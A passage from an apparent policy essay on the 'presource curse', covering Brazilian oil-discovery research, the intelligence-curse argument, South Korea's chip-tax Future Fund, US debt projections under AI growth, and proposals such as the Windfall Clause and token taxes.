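| Health spending per person | −30% | +42% |
| Indices of education and health services | Fell | Fell |

The direction of these results stayed the same when Katovich varied his methods, but the exact sizes are uncertain. In his summary of an earlier draft, *Governing the rocky beginnings of a resource boom*, revenue fell by 27 percent and investment by 57 percent in disappointed places. Since the data end in 2017, the ten-year estimates can use only municipalities whose first discovery came by 2007.

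Katovich estimates that discovery announcements also reduced the average schooling of local candidates by 3.7 percent and of winners by 17.7 percent. He takes this as a sign that the prospect of oil money attracted people who wanted to profit from office, but he found no increase in public jobs for campaign donors. The education results are less secure than those on revenue. In one check with a different comparison group, candidates' schooling fell by only about 1 percent, which was not significant, and the earlier draft put the fall for winners at about 3 percent.

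Where oil revenue had fallen short by election time, sitting councillors were 5 percentage points less likely to win re-election, compared with a usual rate of 62 percent. The estimate for mayors is 12 points, but it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. By contrast, *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) finds that oil royalties that did arrive helped incumbents win re-election in Brazilian municipalities with weak institutions. Katovich cites research showing that political turnover disrupts public services in Brazil, so disappointment may do further damage by causing turnover. But voters may also have good reason to remove politicians who promised too much.

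### Spending in advance or adjusting to disappointment

São Tomé's government appears to have spent money too early. In the Brazilian municipalities, Katovich found no early rise in spending and no significant change in debt, probably because a law from 2000 limits municipal spending and borrowing. The later cuts in disappointed municipalities therefore can't have come from repaying debt from early overspending.

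He attributes them mainly to the costs of adjusting. Construction firms may have moved to places where oil money was paying for public works. In disappointed municipalities, formal employment in construction fell by 47 percent and local tax revenue by 34 percent. Transfers from the federal and state governments fell by 16 percent, which is harder to explain because they depend largely on population and the number of pupils, and Katovich found no significant migration. He leaves the cause to future research. Spending also began to fall just three years after the announcement, before large revenues would have been due. Either local people realised early that the oil would disappoint, or something else was already hurting these places.

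Disappointment cannot explain all of the damage, because education and health services also worsened in municipalities that received their windfall. The announcement alone attracted less-educated politicians, who might be part of the reason services declined whether or not the money arrived. But waste or theft of the oil money could equally explain the decline in municipalities that received it, and Katovich's data do not separate the two explanations.

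## Does the argument apply to states and firms that expect AI wealth?

No published work appears to apply the presource curse to AI, so any claim that it applies is inferred from research on oil and minerals. The closest argument is the intelligence curse, which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out in a series of essays in April 2025. They model it on the resource curse, but they focus mainly on what happens once states and firms live on income from AI.

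### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. A government that depends on income tax gains from good schools and fair courts because they help people earn more. Technology companies similarly pay high salaries because they compete for skilled staff.

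AI that could do almost any job would remove the first reason. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and income would flow to the owners of AI systems and of the chips, land and energy they need. Governments would collect most of their taxes from such companies, so they would earn little by educating people or supporting them when they lose their jobs. People without earnings would also find it harder to make demands. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need some workers.

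Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource rents alone do not determine how well a population fares. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt. They doubt that the threat of revolt would sway a government with advanced AI, because it could detect most threats early.

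A presource curse could begin earlier than the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine propose that the intelligence curse is taking hold when taxes on AI companies supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in countries like Norway and Saudi Arabia, where it supplies about 30 and 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. A presource curse could start while the share was still at that level, if a government spent money on the assumption that it would rise. Unlike the intelligence curse, it doesn't require AI to succeed.

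Drago and Laine come close to describing harm from expectation in two places. They write that the approach of AI able to do all human work has pushed many people to try to seize power quickly, and they mention that OpenAI was changing its corporate structure to remove limits on the profit it could keep. This resembles Vicente's model, in which people compete for position before the oil money arrives, but Drago and Laine don't develop the point.

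Some readers questioned whether the resource curse is a sound basis for the argument. In an online discussion of the essays, one objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevented harm in Norway. Drago replied with work by Terry Lynn Karl and others, who argue that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, and noted that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations. The citation count shows that the view is widely held, but it doesn't answer the objection about comparing countries. His example of Peru is more useful. In the nineteenth century Peru earned large sums from guano, a fertiliser, and a British observer complained that the country treated this temporary income as permanent, abolishing other taxes and spending recklessly.

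Another reader thought that the essays put too much weight on slow economic pressures, and that people were more likely to lose control through coups or propaganda using AI. An author replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter to the economy. Neither discussed what governments might do before the income arrives.

### South Korea's chip revenue

South Korea already has to decide what to do with money from the AI boom. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips for the data centres that American cloud companies are building, and the boom has raised tax revenue. According to Lee Hee-kyung (2026), in *막대한 세수로 탄생한 미래기금*, national tax revenue in 2027 should be almost 50 percent higher than the original 2026 budget assumed. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget of 825 trillion won ($621 billion), about 13 percent above the initial 2026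 budget. It also approved a Future Fund to save or invest part of the extra revenue.

The fund's planned size grew quickly. In August the government expected at least 100 trillion won (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). By September it proposed 162.3 trillion. *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (The Korea Herald, 2026) puts the final figure at 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion.

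Most of this money seems to lie between revenue received and revenue hoped for. About 39 trillion won is "excess" revenue, meaning tax receipts above the official forecast. Another 158.5 trillion is "windfall" revenue, meaning receipts above their long-term trend, and appears to come largely from taxes due in 2027. *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil* (Jun, 2026) reported in August that total tax revenue would exceed 600 trillion won if the chip boom and the rise in share prices continued. But companies settle much of their corporate tax after the year ends, so part of the 2027 revenue will be tax on profits they have already made. The government is waiting months for this revenue, while an oil state may wait seven years or more.

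The main dispute was over whether the government should save while in debt. Under the September plan, it would spend 45.4 trillion won from the fund on programmes, use 12.5 trillion mainly to reduce new borrowing, and keep 104.4 trillion in reserve. Yeo Dong-jun (2026) reported in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈* that 52 economists objected that public debt would rise by 106 trillion won in the same year. Kim Woo-cheol, president of the Korean Association of Public Finance, said this amounted to borrowing 100 trillion won to build a 100 trillion won reservoir. The economists pointed out that the government was paying 4.07 percent on its bonds and expected to earn 3.85 percent on the reserve. On 104.4 trillion won, the difference would cost about 230 billion won a year, or roughly $170 million.

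Ryu Deok-hyun, a presidential adviser, replied that the reserve is an asset and that saving for a crisis or a fall in tax revenue is responsible. The cost is small for a country of Korea's size. Unlike Ghana, which borrowed far more than it saved, Korea would borrow about as much as it saved, so it could repay most of the new debt if it abandoned the plan.

A bigger risk is that temporary revenue will pay for permanent commitments, as it did in Peru. Yeo reports that a parliamentary review of 129 projects in the fund found that 40 percent of programme spending went to existing projects, which the government had moved from elsewhere in the budget. One project improves the ratio of teachers to children in childcare, an improvement that would be hard to reverse if chip sales fell. The IMF welcomed the reserve but warned against using such volatile revenue for permanent spending.

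Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the IMF, gave a similar warning in Seoul in November. According to *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks* (Im, 2026), he expects the AI bubble to burst at some point and hurt Korea badly, and he urged the government not to expand its commitments too fast. He said Korea's strong starting position "is going to make the demands very big." But he thought Korea was much better off with the boom than without it.

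Korea has stronger checks than most of the countries in the oil studies. Kwon Gu-seong (2026), in *미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약… 국회 재정통제성도 약화 가능성*, reported that a National Assembly committee review warned that the fund had an unstable revenue base and gave the government too much discretion. The opposition wanted to use the extra revenue to repay debt. *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the final deal cut the share of the fund's spending that ministers may adjust without parliament from 30 to 20 percent. The law also lets the government redeem bonds with any surplus in the fund.

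Even the money Korea has already received depends partly on expectation. American companies buy its chips because they expect future profits from AI, so Korea resembles a country that sells drilling equipment during an oil rush and gets paid before anyone knows how much oil there is. If the buyers lose confidence, Korea can lose the revenue even if it made no mistake about its own resources.

### Can the United States grow out of its debt?

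The American deficit long predates the AI boom, so the government did not start borrowing because it expected AI wealth. That expectation could still do harm if it gave politicians a reason to put off tax rises or spending cuts. According to a Guardian analysis described in *AI won't fix America's debt, Guardian analysis argues* (Popa, 2026), the White House is counting on AI growth to fix the debt, but budget experts think the numbers fall well short.

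Officials who see growth as the way out of debt do not always link that growth to AI themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting that the world can only grow its way out of debt. Rebecca Patterson, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, assumed that he meant growth from AI.

Her figures make it possible to work out how much growth this would take. Public debt is about 100 percent of GDP, the deficit before interest is 2.6 percent, the interest rate after inflation is 1.4 percent, and the economy grows by about 2 percent a year. The yearly change in the debt ratio is roughly

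deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio.

With these numbers, the ratio of debt to GDP would rise by 2.6 + (1.4 − 2.0) = 2 percentage points in the first year. After ten years debt would be about 120 percent of GDP, as the Congressional Budget Office also projects. To keep the ratio at 100 percent, growth would have to double to 4 percent a year throughout the decade.

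Natasha Sarin, president of the Yale Budget Lab, told Patterson that economists' moderate projection is that AI will raise productivity growth to about 2.5 percent a year, from 1.8 percent over the past decade. If that added 0.7 points to GDP growth and nothing else changed, debt would be meaningfully lower but would still reach about 112 percent of GDP. The White House Council of Economic Advisers expects two years of 4 percent growth, but forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg generally expect growth to slow, mainly because there will be fewer workers.

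Taxes may also be harder to find even if growth rises, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year. Many governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so if AI moves income from workers to shareholders, each extra dollar of GDP could yield less revenue.

AI could be useful and profitable and still leave the government with more debt than it had planned for, just as an oil field can produce oil and bring in much less revenue than forecast. In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (Baker, 2026), Dean Baker argues that debt should not concern anyone if AI is a bubble about to collapse, or if it is about to transform the economy, but Sarin's moderate projection fits neither case.

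### Is overinvestment by AI firms a curse?

Companies are the ones most clearly spending money they expect to earn from AI, and they borrow to do it. The Bank of England has warned that debt-financed AI investment could threaten financial stability. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Companies Are Trying to Hide a Staggering Amount of Debt*, accuses AI companies of trying to conceal how much they owe.

Heavy borrowing doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Oil companies have to build wells before they can sell oil, and data centres have to be built before they can earn anything. Borrowing to build them is an ordinary business risk if the company's shareholders and lenders understand the risk and bear the loss when the investment fails.

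Firms' bets on AI wealth would look more like the presource curse if executives could gain from the expectation and leave others with the loss. An executive might raise money and sell shares at a high price while privately doubting the forecasts, much as a politician can collect a signature bonus for oil that may not exist. Opaque financing would make this easier, because lenders could not tell how much risk they were taking. But a warning about financial stability is not evidence that executives behave this way. Firms also face checks that ministers do not, since lenders can refuse them new loans and competitors can take customers from them.

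Outsiders could suffer even if every firm were well run. Baker estimates that AI investment in the United States is 1.6 percent of GDP and would fall to nearly zero if a bubble burst. Workers, suppliers and the governments that tax them would lose income. The boom can also hurt other industries while it lasts. Rogoff expects demand from AI to push up the prices of land and minerals, which would raise those industries' costs. This is similar to Dutch disease, and it can happen before AI investment has paid off.

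### How AI differs from oil

Forecasts were usually too high in the African oil cases, but with AI they have often been too low. Even superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. Korea's tax receipts have also exceeded official forecasts.

This gives some reason to doubt that a presource curse is under way, because the harm depends largely on people expecting more than they get. But better AI does not guarantee larger profits. AI companies also have to pay for chips, electricity and research, so a company can beat every revenue forecast and still fail to earn rent, meaning lasting profits above a normal return.

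Competition makes profits from AI harder to predict than oil income. An oil field can't be moved or copied, whereas AI companies and chipmakers can be undercut by their rivals. *Korea still riding AI investment supercycle, but risks are building* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) reports a warning from Rhee Chang-yong, a former governor of the Bank of Korea, that Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly if they used their growing cash reserves to invest during a downturn. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but a government that had planned to tax the profits would not get the revenue.

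Governments also have less to sell before AI wealth arrives than they do before oil wealth arrives. Most states own the oil under their territory and can sell licences to explore for it. AI rents go first to private shareholders, and a state receives only what it can tax. Companies may be able to move profits abroad if taxes rise. The government can still borrow against its general tax revenue.

The leading AI states have stronger institutions than most of the countries in the oil studies, and Cust and Mihalyi found no significant growth shortfall where limits on leaders' power were strong. But rich states have the disadvantage that they can borrow very large sums with little resistance from lenders, who may restrain early spending in poorer countries.

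### Claiming a share in advance

Some proposals would settle who gets the money before AI profits become very large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. A company gives up little by promising this while nobody knows which firm will succeed, and the promise is harder to obtain from a firm that already has the money. A token tax would charge for AI use by the token, the small unit of text that models process. It could raise money now, even from companies that make no profit. Public funds such as Korea's hold a share of the revenue for later use.

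These schemes could make people expect too much, as oil and gas announcements did in Africa. New institutions may not prevent the harm, just as they didn't in São Tomé. A public fund for AI wealth might lead voters to expect payments and ministries to plan around them. Korea's fund already has accounts for young people, regional development and education, each with supporters who will want the money to continue.

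How dangerous this is depends on what the scheme promises. Under the Windfall Clause, a company that never makes extraordinary profits owes nothing, so nobody can count on a fixed sum. A government that promised every citizen a set yearly payment from AI profits would have to borrow or cut other spending if the profits fell short. A token tax avoids part of this problem because the government can wait to see how much the tax raises before spending the money.

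For public funds, the rules on saving and spending matter most. The Korean economists wanted the government to run a surplus first and save only from that surplus. Kim Hak-soo of the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, proposed that the law specify when the government may add to the fund, how it should invest the money and when it may withdraw it. Tanzania wrote a fiscal rule into law before its gas arrived. Such rules can stop a government from spending money it doesn't yet have, though they can't make its forecasts more accurate.
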